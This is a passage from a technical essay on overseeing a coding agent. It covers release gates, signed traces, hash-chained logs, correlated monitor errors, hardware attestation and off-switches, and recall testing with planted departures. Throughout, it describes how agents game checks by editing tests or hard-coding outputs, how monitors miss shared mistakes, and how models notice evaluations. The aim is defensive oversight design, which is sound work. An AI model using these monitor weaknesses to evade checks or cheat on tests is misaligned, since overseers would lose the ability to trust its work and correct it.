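The company can still meet all three requirements for the part of the system that decides whether to release a repair. A small, checked program should make that decision and treat the language model's verdict as advice.

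In *Tether*, one part works out what a command would do, and a separate engine, written in the proof-checking language Lean, applies the policy. Developers can improve the first part without changing the engine. But if the first part misunderstands a command, the engine will apply a correct rule to the wrong facts.

*Agenra* (2026) also puts a verified core between an agent and its tools. The core enforces rules that the tools' responses cannot change. Where a rule requires approval, the core confirms that an approval exists and lets the agent use it only once. It can't check whether the reviewer judged correctly, and it would have the same limitation with a "pass" from a language model.

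For each repair, the company's gate would do the following:

1. Compare the existing test files with the copies saved when the job started.
2. Confirm that the repair passed the hidden tests and that the agent attached its list of failing or doubtful tests.
3. Confirm that the monitor passed this exact repair and trace under the current criteria.
4. Release the repair if every check succeeds, and otherwise hold it for an engineer.

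Engineers could review a program this short line by line. The third check matters because the agent might edit its code after receiving a pass, so each verdict should include a fingerprint of the repair it covers.

Holding a repair also gives the slower parts time to work. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor which can only release or refuse an action must decide immediately, so it will either block legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* instead holds an action's effects until it has reached a decision. It reports any refusal to the agent so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the action had succeeded.

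If something in the trace leads the language model to pass a bad repair, the gate will still catch an altered test, because comparing files requires no judgement about text. It might not catch a hard-coded output that the hidden tests also miss. The company can limit the damage by giving the monitor no tools and accepting only a verdict and a quoted passage from it. *Trident* (2026) applies the same principle to rules by showing its policy-writing model only the user's request, the standing policy and the tool definitions, because a model that had read untrusted text could write rules that depend on it. For the same reason, the model that reads the agent's traces should not be able to revise the criteria.

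### Separate accounts, machines and people

The coding agent should run under an account that can change only its working copy of the customer's program. The monitor needs a different account that can read traces and write verdicts, preferably on a different machine. The gate needs a third account. Staff who administer the agent should not also administer the monitor, or one stolen password would give access to both.

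As the model produces each token of the trace, the server running it should send a copy to a recorder that accepts additions but no edits or deletions, and sends nothing back. The copy has to come from the server because the agent could change a file saved in its own folder before the recorder collected it.

The criteria also need protection from people. The company already requires someone outside the interested teams to approve changes. It can enforce this by having the gate reject any criteria file without valid signatures from two authorised people, at least one of them from outside those teams. This prevents one careless or dishonest person from changing the criteria alone, though two acting together could.

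The company should also keep approvals on a server that the agent cannot write to, and tie each one to the exact text approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat interface recorded a click on "confirm", but the server that issues permissions held no approval for that recipient and attachment. The agent's own record of a click on its own screen didn't establish that anyone had authorised the email.

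### Signed traces

A digital signature lets the monitor check where a trace came from. The model's server holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the trace, the job number and the model version. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but can't produce a new one. If a single token in the trace changes after signing, the check fails.

The signing key must stay out of the agent's reach, since an agent that could use it could sign anything. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the text, not that the text reflects the model's computation or that the server was running the right software. Hardware attestation is used to check the software. A company that rents its model would need the provider to do the signing, and would usually receive a signed summary.

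### A log that exposes edits

Verdicts and approvals go into a log, which someone might later want to rewrite. A hash chain makes this detectable. It uses cryptographic hashes, like the one that can seal the wording of the criteria. In practice nobody can find a second text with the same hash, and each entry's hash, computed by a function *H*, also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ)

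The two bars mean that the software joins the two pieces of text, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose job 4,182 produces three entries, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent submits repair | 7c1e |
| 2 | Monitor flags altered test | b20f |
| 3 | Engineer rejects repair | 49da |

After each entry, the software sends the latest hash to a machine that the agent's team doesn't control. If someone later changes entry 2 to "Monitor passes repair", the new text gives the hash e613, which doesn't match the stored b20f. The editor could replace b20f with e613 and recompute the third hash as 05c8, which would make the log consistent with itself. But the other machine still holds the original third hash, 49da, so an auditor can see that someone has rewritten the log. If that machine kept all three hashes, the auditor can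 also see that the first matches and the second doesn't, so the earliest change was to entry 2.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a more elaborate version for agents. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, with no false alarms, and added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If each of the company's jobs produced 50 events, the system would add 2.4 milliseconds per job and about 2.6 gigabytes a day. It can also publish its hashes on a public blockchain, at $2.30 per 100,000 events, or $115 a day for the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues think publishing the hashes is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient.

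Their recorder leaves out reasoning traces because they vary between models and raise privacy and ownership concerns, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. But it keeps sensitive material in encrypted storage outside the chain and puts only a hash of it in the log. The coding company could store its reasoning traces this way where its contracts allow.

The hash chain protects only entries whose hashes left the machine before an attacker took it over. The attacker can rewrite any other entries and add false ones. Sending hashes more often leaves fewer entries that an attacker can rewrite.

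### Entries that nobody wrote

If the monitor had never written entry 2, entries 1 and 3 would form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness. It protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

Zhao gives a short proof that signing a log can't reveal whether its keeper left something out. Two different histories can have the same log. In one, the log covers everything the agent did. In the other, the agent also did something forbidden, and the log's keeper omitted it. The signatures and hashes are valid in both, so an auditor who reads only that log can't tell which history is real. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the records kept by the software that runs an agent. A hash chain over those records flagged none of them, while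 a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The remedy is to have a second component keep its own record. This component must be outside the agent's control, and every relevant action has to pass through it. At the coding company, the release system can record every repair that reaches a customer, and the model's server can count the tokens the model generates. If the release log contains a repair with no matching verdict, something bypassed the monitor. If the server counted 20,000 tokens but the recorder holds only 18,500, part of the trace is missing.

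A single repair released without a verdict disproves the claim that the monitor checks everything. To support the claim, the company needs a log that would record any such release, so every repair must be released through the process the log covers.

### A monitor that shares the agent's mistakes

A well-protected monitor can still be a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent misreads a specification and treats a stored answer as a permitted constant. A monitor built on the same model may misread the specification in the same way.

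The monitor should always start with a fresh conversation, even if it uses the agent's model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions, either as something the model had just done or as material in a fresh conversation. Models rated actions as safer and more correct when these appeared to be their own. On software patches, models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, compared with 89% when they gave the rating in the same turn as the patch. Telling a model outright that it had written something had little effect.

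Evidence on whether models favour their own family's work is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge answers. It found that judges were modestly lenient towards their own family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites one study in which same-family answers gained 3.4 to 8.4 points, and another of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested monitors from the same family as the model under study and found no sign of favouritism.

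There is stronger evidence that models share mistakes, which can happen without favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Using a monitor from another provider may therefore help less than expected, especially if both models are highly accurate.

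### What a different model adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let the claim be "this repair contains no departure", and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of real departures that two monitors miss. The share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

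Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two monitors' errors. When it is zero, each monitor is equally likely to miss a departure whether or not the other misses it. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of departures and the other 5%. On a day with 1,000 departures, both would miss 5 if their errors were uncorrelated, and 50 if the weaker monitor also missed everything the better one missed.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on fixed claims. With one type of activation probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those values, the company's two monitors would both miss about 29 or 22 departures, respectively. The tested pairs showed even less benefit from mixing families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with that probe, and 8.4% within families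 and 8.9% across them with another type. Differences in accuracy between models outweighed the gain from mixing families, so a less accurate monitor from another provider could easily be a worse choice than a more accurate one from the same provider.

Their method can also reveal some shared errors without labelled examples. The company could ask both monitors, in separate conversations, whether a function computes its answer and whether it only returns a stored one. If both monitors say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But if both get both questions wrong, their answers are consistent and the check misses the errors.

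Some people reply that a company can combine several different monitors and let them correct one another. The results depend on the task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With *k* = 9 judges and an average error correlation *φ* of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. On a second set of questions, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 percentage points.

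*SynthAVE* (2026) reported a better result with a panel of 21 judge configurations checking product labels. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Adding a judge from a new model family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

The company could hold a repair if either of two monitors flags it, rather than requiring a majority. At a correlation of 0.26, the pair above would miss about 22 of 1,000 departures, compared with 50 for the better monitor alone. But if each monitor wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 acceptable jobs, the pair could raise up to 3,960 false alarms a day, twice as many as one monitor would.

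*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The company would therefore probably gain more from evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading, such as a file comparison, which can't repeat a misreading of the specification. Hidden tests could repeat a misreading if a language model wrote them, so engineers should write the expected outputs themselves.

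## Building the monitor into hardware

Separate accounts and outside logs protect a monitor from the coding agent and from any one dishonest employee. They offer less protection against someone who controls the operating system it runs on, so some researchers want to move part of the monitor into hardware. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, argues that software safeguards are vulnerable because they operate at the same level as the models they constrain.

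A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the processor loads the next program, which loads another, until the kernel, the core of the operating system, is running. Ordinary programs such as the monitor start last and have the fewest privileges. The kernel can change their memory, so whoever controls the kernel could change a flagged result to a pass without altering the monitor's files.

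Hardware protection matters most when the people relying on a monitor don't trust the people running it. A customer might want evidence that the company's monitor checked every repair. Two rival governments might each want evidence that the other is keeping to an agreement on AI, and several of the hardware proposals are designed for that situation.

### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how it works in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read. With a random number added to keep the statement fresh, the process runs as follows:

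1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each program before running it and adds the hash to a running record, in the same way as a log's hash chain.
2. The person checking the machine sends it a new random number.
3. The chip signs the running record and the random number with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The checker verifies the signature and the certificate, then compares the record with the value that the approved software would produce.

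Changing even one line of the monitor's code would change the final value, which would expose an operator who replaced the approved monitor with a lookalike that passes everything.

The attestation describes the monitor's software as it was when it loaded, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes over the running monitor through a bug. It also covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If the monitor sends each trace to a language model on another server, the attestation the customer receives contains no information about that model.

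The checker also has to know what the approved program does. Gloria Z points out that a program running exactly as written might protect a user's data or keep all of it, so someone has to audit the code.

Attestation also depends on the chip and its manufacturer, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden fault into a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the fault.

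Several cloud providers already rent out protected virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, can attest to its own state. The largest models don't fit in one protected environment, so several environments would have to attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. The Future of Life Institute describes a working demonstration that ran a model in an Intel enclave, with reliable usage counts and an off-switch. The demonstration used ordinary processors, and its performance was a barrier to real use.

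### Replay counters

A signature stays valid, so an attacker can record a genuine message and send it again. If a signed licence allows a chip to run for one day, the chip's owner might try to reuse the licence every day.

A replay counter prevents this. Each message carries a number, and the receiver accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. Alternatively, the receiver can issue a new random number each time and accept only a reply that includes it, as in attestation.

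The counter has to keep its value through a power cut, because old messages would become valid again if it returned to zero. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests storing it in antifuses, tiny components that a chip can set once and never reset. However, setting one takes a high-voltage supply that an attacker might disable. Random numbers need no lasting memory, but it is hard to verify that a generator is random. Both methods establish only that a message is new, so its verdict could still be wrong.

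### Seals and enclosures

Someone with physical access could open the machine and attach probes to its wiring. A tamper-evident seal shows afterwards that the machine was opened. It needs no battery, but it works only if someone inspects it, and only where discovering the tampering at that inspection is soon enough. Cankaya treats seals as one layer of defence among several and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards also watch the equipment.

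*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a tamper-responsive enclosure in which a fine mesh of conducting wire surrounds the electronics and sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the measurements change, and the device immediately erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by setting thousands of antifuses. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone disconnects the power, and losing the battery also triggers the response.

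Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic processors with tamper-detecting enclosures for more than 20 years. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that conducting 700 watts of heat from a chip through two centimetres of copper would leave the chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. They expect engineers to solve the cooling problem, but they don't know whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, or at what cost per device. A false tamper alarm would also be expensive because it would destroy a working chip.

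### A guard on the chip or beside it

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes putting a monitor, built as a second layer of silicon, on top of the AI chips inside cars, drones and medical devices. The monitor would read the main chip's inputs and outputs, along with sensors for heat, power and activity. It would compare these readings with normal patterns and with the results of backup models, some of which would use separate cameras or other sensors. If the main model appeared compromised, the backup models would take over.

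Kurshan and colleagues describe the design and estimate its overheads but report no working device. The design seems better suited to detecting an attack on a car's vision system than to checking reasoning. Instructions hidden in an image might cause unusual activity in the part of the chip that processes images. The coding agent would probably leave no such sign, because writing 20.00 in a test takes about as much computation as writing 19.99. A reference monitor must also be simple enough for people to analyse completely, and the guard layer would be far too complex for that because it would contain models that keep learning.

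FlexHEG, a design by Petrie and colleagues, puts a small secure processor in the enclosure with the AI chip. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. Ideally, the processor would also read the chip's instructions, usage figures and snapshots of its memory. It would check this information against rules in its own software and block any operation that broke one, leaving the chip unharmed.

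Most of the rules discussed involve quantities. To limit the computation used to train a model, for example, each secure processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, and the next processor would add its own computation to the total. A processor would block any operation that took the total over the limit.

Judging a trace is much harder, because the secure processor is too small to run a capable language model. Petrie and colleagues suggest running such a model on the AI chip and having the secure processor recheck a random sample of the model's calculations. They don't specify how this would work. In August 2024 they reported an effort to build a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements.

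### Checking the model and cutting it off

A monitor might also be checking output from the wrong model. Intel's patent application, *Methods and Apparatus to Verify the Integrity of a Model*, addresses this problem. According to The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI*, the method runs the model offline on inputs chosen to exercise as much of the network as possible and stores the outputs as a reference. After deployment, it runs the same inputs in a trusted execution environment and compares the results with the reference, layer by layer. A mismatch suggests that someone has tampered with the model.

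The application describes a method but reports no trial of it. The comparison could catch an altered copy of the coding agent's model, but it would pass an unaltered model that cheats, for example by editing tests, because the reference outputs would come from that same model.

Forzani's thesis addresses how to enforce an outside monitor's decision to stop a model. An operator who controls the software could ignore an ordinary stop command. In Forzani's design, a circuit on the chip scans data on its way to memory for a 64-byte trigger message from the monitor. It checks the message against a secret key and a replay counter. If both checks pass, it disables or slows the chip. The circuit never reads the model's reasoning, so any judgement about it has to come from the monitor.

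Forzani implemented the circuit in chip-design code for two graphics processors and confirmed that it accepted genuine triggers and rejected replayed ones. Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at a billion cycles a second. By comparison, an agent writing 50 tokens a second takes 20,000 microseconds per token. Nearly all the delay in stopping an agent would therefore come from the monitor.

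This cut-off does nothing if the trigger never arrives. Petrie's embedded off-switch instead stops work unless valid licences keep arriving. It uses thousands of small circuits spread through the chip, each with an allowance that starts at zero at power-on, rises with every valid licence and falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's ordinary work, such as addition. A missing licence therefore has the same effect as a refusal, just as the coding company's release gate holds any repair that has no verdict. Petrie has only described this design.

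A chip that needs regular permission to run will also stop when the network fails. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, but then a chip could keep running for days after someone decided to stop it. Using either kind of switch in response to an altered test could also stop many unrelated jobs running on the same chip, whereas the gate can hold back a single repair.

### Recording everything and checking a sample

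Cankaya's 2026 working draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates recording from judging. It assumes a data centre's owner and the outside party checking it are rival states, and neither trusts the other's chips. Nobody has built the whole system, though some of its parts are on sale.

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They hash it and send the checker only the hashes, while the owner keeps the traffic itself.
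2. The checker later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated room in the data centre.
3. Separate computers trusted by the owner, the checker and a third party confirm that the data match the hashes. They then rerun the model's work and compare it with the agreed rules.
4. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room. By default, it contains only the hashes of the data that passed.

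If the owner can't supply matching data, the check fails. If the rerun gives a different output, or the computers' results differ, an investigation follows. The rules could also require AI systems to keep their reasoning readable, and a language model in the room could help judge whether they do.

The few parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. One is a splitter made of two glass fibres fused together, which lets each side see exactly what the other's equipment sends. The taps would run no software. The machine that reruns the work never receives the claimed output, so it can't copy that output.

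Rerunning a model exactly is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. The owner would have to record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. Intel's comparison would also have to allow for rounding differences.

The chance of finding at least one violation in a random sample of *n* jobs is:

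1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here *p* is the share of jobs that contain a violation. If 1 in 1,000 of the coding company's repairs contains a violation, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. If the reader recognises only 80% of violations, a 95% chance of recognising at least one requires a sample of about 3,750.

Those 3,000 jobs would contain only about 3 of the day's 100 departures. This may be enough to deter a state that can't risk being caught even once, which is what Cankaya intends, but it would let nearly all the bad repairs reach customers. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the sample would also produce about 30 false flags. Cankaya acknowledges that it is hard to tell cheating from technical error and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate.

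### How much a device can read

If a model has 80 layers and each layer produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for one token take up 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. The figures in the table are for such a model running on servers that produce 10,000 tokens a second across all their jobs.

| What the device reads | Data per second | Data per 20,000-token trace |
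|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers, every token | 13 GB | 26 GB |
| All 80 layers, every 1,000th token | 13 MB | 26 MB |
| One layer, every token | 164 MB | 328 MB |
| One layer, every 40th token | 4 MB | 8 MB |
| The text, at 4 bytes a token | 40 KB | 80 KB |

At the coding company's two billion tokens a day, the text would fill about 8 gigabytes and the activations about 2.6 million gigabytes, which is too much to store routinely.

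A device beside the chip could receive the activations from every layer, which total 13 gigabytes a second. The links between AI chips carry about 900 gigabytes a second, so this would use less than 2% of their capacity. It would exceed the 12.5 gigabytes a second that a 100-gigabit network cable carries, so a device that reads every layer has to sit close to the chip, process the activations as they arrive and discard them. A small processor could run a linear probe on one layer at every token, which takes about 164 million arithmetic operations a second, but it couldn't run a language model that turns activations into sentences.

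Reading less often saves bandwidth but can miss short decisions, as snapshots of a trace can. To catch a decision that lasts 40 tokens, reading one layer at every 40th token is better than reading all layers at every 1,000th, and it needs less than a third of the bandwidth. Reading a single layer works only if engineers know which layer carries the signal.

Text is compact enough for a device to record all of it. Cankaya chooses tokens as the main evidence because they carry the most readable meaning, and makes hashes or compressed versions of activations optional. If the coding company runs its own model, it could similarly record every token, then rerun only the flagged jobs to recover their activations.

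### What a hardware certificate would prove

Suppose the company sends each customer a signed certificate with the finished repair. The certificate contains the verdict and hashes of the monitor's software, the criteria and the trace. If the hardware is sound, the customer can confirm that the approved monitor ran on this trace under these criteria, and that nobody changed the trace or the verdict after signing. Rerunning the job could also confirm that the agent's model produced the trace from the recorded input.

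The certificate can't show that the trace is faithful. In the thyroid experiments, the model's reasoning left out the patient's sex even when it had affected the diagnosis. Secure hardware would have preserved those traces with the omission intact.

Hardware also cannot show that the criteria are right. If the criteria banned only changes to test files, a repair that returned stored answers could receive a valid certificate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make a similar distinction between verifying that a developer followed a technical rule and establishing that the rule serves its purpose. Secure hardware does not improve the monitor's recall either. The company should print the measured recall on the certificate, because customers may otherwise take "verified" to mean "correct".

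### Cost, privacy and control of the keys

Some published estimates of the overhead are low. Forzani's circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area, and 10,000 of Petrie's off-switch circuits would occupy about 0.5% of an H100's. Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all traffic between chips would take roughly 3% of an H100's computing power, based on traffic of 900 billion bytes a second and about 60 operations per byte. But Kurshan and colleagues estimate that their guard layer would add 3.75% to the manufacturing cost of expensive systems and nearly 60% to that of the cheapest.

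These figures leave out much of the engineering, and nobody yet knows how often enclosures would destroy chips by mistake. Cankaya wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Checking only a sample makes this more plausible.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, could replace some of the trusted hardware. They are still slow, though. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to length, proving a pass over one of the coding agent's traces would take more than two hours.

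Privacy is a harder objection to answer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that careless designs could expose trade secrets and help governments watch their citizens. A reasoning monitor could be especially intrusive, because traces contain whatever users have told the model.

Supporters reply that the checking can happen where the data already are. Cankaya's taps send out only hashes, and FlexHEG would report nothing without the owner's knowledge. Gloria Z argues that a protected environment could force every request through safety filters without letting anyone read users' conversations. This limits who sees the data, but the people who write the rules still decide what the filters look for. Petrie and colleagues concede that their mechanism could make mass surveillance more efficient. As they note, a government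 could already require cloud companies to monitor their customers, but cheaper, more reliable surveillance would still increase the danger.

Whoever holds the signing keys could also change the rules or shut down chips. FlexHEG would accept an update only if *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed it, for example five of seven, so no single government or company could impose one. But an update can also change the list of authorised parties, so a large enough group could remove its opponents. To limit such abuse, Petrie and colleagues suggest giving chip owners a permanent right to return to a minimal set of rules, perhaps only a limit on how many chips can work together. This would protect owners from later overreach but also let them drop a requirement to monitor reasoning.

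Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences for Petrie's off-switches, and losing every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends shared control of the keys, different keys for different batches of chips, and backups in several places. Each backup is another target for thieves, so shared control has to cover the backups.

### Waiting for new chips

New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. The models and the ways they reason could change considerably in that time. FlexHEG deals with this by making the rules updatable. Cankaya proposes attaching simple taps to existing servers within weeks or months and keeping the complicated judgements in software. Newer software could then re-examine old records, so a cheater would have to anticipate checks that don't exist yet.

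Baker and colleagues compared network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, and security features inside chips. Features inside chips could give the fullest view, but they depend on suppliers a rival state may not trust, and insecure chips might need replacing. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing machines, though the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three until researchers solve several open problems.

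The coding company faces a much weaker opponent and doesn't have to wait. It could run its recorder and release gate in a protected virtual machine from a cloud provider, publish the code and let customers check the attestation. If the monitor's language model runs elsewhere, it would need its own attestation. This is worth the trouble if customers or regulators want proof that the company can't quietly switch off its monitor. If only the company's engineers rely on the verdicts, separate accounts and an outside copy of the log are probably enough.

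## Testing the monitor, and retesting it when the model changes

A recall figure is worth printing on a certificate only if it comes from a sound test. In the company's first trial, engineers inspected all 100,000 of one day's jobs, which they can't do for every new version of the monitor. Reading a random sample of the jobs that passed takes less work but finds few missed departures. With 100 missed departures among 97,120 passed jobs, an engineer who reads 300 of them has about a 27% chance of finding even one. The company will learn more by planting known departures and counting how many the monitor flags.

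### Planting known departures

The test has six steps:

1. Record the versions of the agent, monitor, criteria and threshold, and leave them alone until the test is over.
2. Set aside held-out jobs, meaning jobs that nobody used to write the criteria, adjust the monitor's prompt, fit a probe or choose the threshold.
3. Mix 300 known departures into ordinary work, and hide the list of them from the monitor and from the engineers who review flags. The release gate holds these repairs back whatever the verdict.
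4. Include acceptable jobs that resemble departures, such as programs with legitimate lookup tables.
5. Run simpler checks on the same jobs for comparison.
6. Report recall and the false-alarm rate with intervals. Precision has to come from ordinary work, where departures are much rarer.

The agent should write the planted departures itself, because a trace edited by an engineer may be easier or harder to catch than a real one. Impossible tasks are a good source of departures. When Ozer and Nti gave agents tests that contradicted the specification, three of the five models cheated in most of their attempts.

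However, a capable agent may recognise such a job as a test and behave differently. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The company should therefore also test the monitor on real departures that the file comparison or hidden tests caught in daily work. These cases are biased too, because they leave out any that the company's present checks miss.

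### What the trace adds

The monitor should outperform both a program that always returns the most common verdict and a copy of itself that reads the code without the trace. If the copy does equally well, the monitor is gaining nothing from the traces, even if its score is high.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) made the second comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that reading the trace raised catch rates by more than 50 percentage points when the agent was GPT-5, but by much less when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests two possible reasons for the smaller gain: it had only summaries of Claude's traces, and its monitors caught Claude very often without reading them.

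Engineers should compare the monitor's results with and without the trace case by case. Suppose the monitor catches 270 of the 300 planted departures with the trace and 262 without it, at the same false-alarm rate. If it catches 12 departures only with the trace and 4 only without it, the two versions differ on 16 departures. Tossing a fair coin 16 times gives a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time, so the trace may not have helped.

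### How much 300 cases can establish

A monitor that catches all 300 planted departures could still have a miss rate near 1%, which would let through about 10 bad repairs on a day with 1,000 departures. A monitor with a 1% miss rate has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor misses none of *n* cases, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted departures with no misses.

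If the monitor catches 270 of the 300, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of 86% to 93%. If the engineers had planted only 30 and the monitor had caught 27, the interval would be 74% to 97%.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent, so thirty variations on one hard-coded postage table should count as closer to one case than to thirty. The intervals also account only for sampling error, so they can't correct for the bias that arises if planted departures are easier to spot than real ones.

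### A jury that lost to a constant answer

Li and colleagues, who defined the four access tiers, ran two studies in November 2026 that show how much depends on the comparison.

In the first, three open models analysed 200 pieces of code and reported whether each had a security flaw, what kind it was and whether anyone could exploit it. A jury of three GPT models then rated 59 held-out analyses by the smallest model, DeepSeek-14B, as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. Their ratings matched a human reviewer's in 42% of cases. Rating every analysis correct would have matched the reviewer in 53%.

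The jury was too lenient, rating only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses across the three models as incorrect. According to one analysis, null characters, which mark where a piece of text ends, would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, although the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the jury became too strict and accepted almost nothing.

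The researchers deliberately gave extra weight to cases where the monitor went wrong, so the 42% does not estimate accuracy on ordinary work. The jury did somewhat better at separating correct analyses from all others, at 66% against a baseline of 53%, but that difference could be due to chance. Still, a second human expert given the same material agreed moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.56, while the jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15, so the material was enough to support better judgments than the jury made.

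The researchers also trained probes to detect whether DeepSeek-14B's trace identified a flaw, followed the data through the program, or assessed whether an attacker could use the flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Simple classifiers given only the text did about as well. The model was rereading its own trace, so the probes may have detected what it was reading rather than how it had reached its answer.

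Changing the activations gave better evidence. Removing the pattern that one probe had found changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it suggests that the pattern affected the answer. The jury's failure is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the traces were unfaithful.

### A perfect score that did not need the trace

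In the second study, Li and colleagues added a misleading hint to each of 398 multiple-choice questions. The hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. DeepSeek-14B gave the suggested answer to 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the hint.

The researchers tested a GPT-5.4 monitor on 11 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 11 in which it had not. The monitor received the question, the trace, the final answer and the answer key, and classified all 22 cases correctly. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 84.6% to 100%.

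A rule that used only the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, because the model gave the hinted answer in every changed case and the correct answer in all the others. The study therefore provides no evidence that reading the trace helped.

It also did not determine whether the traces were faithful. Among the selected cases, 73% of traces mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't show how the hint affected the answer. Seven attempts to locate the hint's influence in a specific part of the network all failed. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

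### A licensing statement for the coding agent

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing reasoning attach a licensing statement, where "licensed" means justified by the evidence. The statement lists the property claimed, the access tier and material examined, and each link between the evidence and the claim. Each link is supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported, conditionally licensed if at least one is assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

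Here is a statement for the company's rule on fixed outputs, with invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
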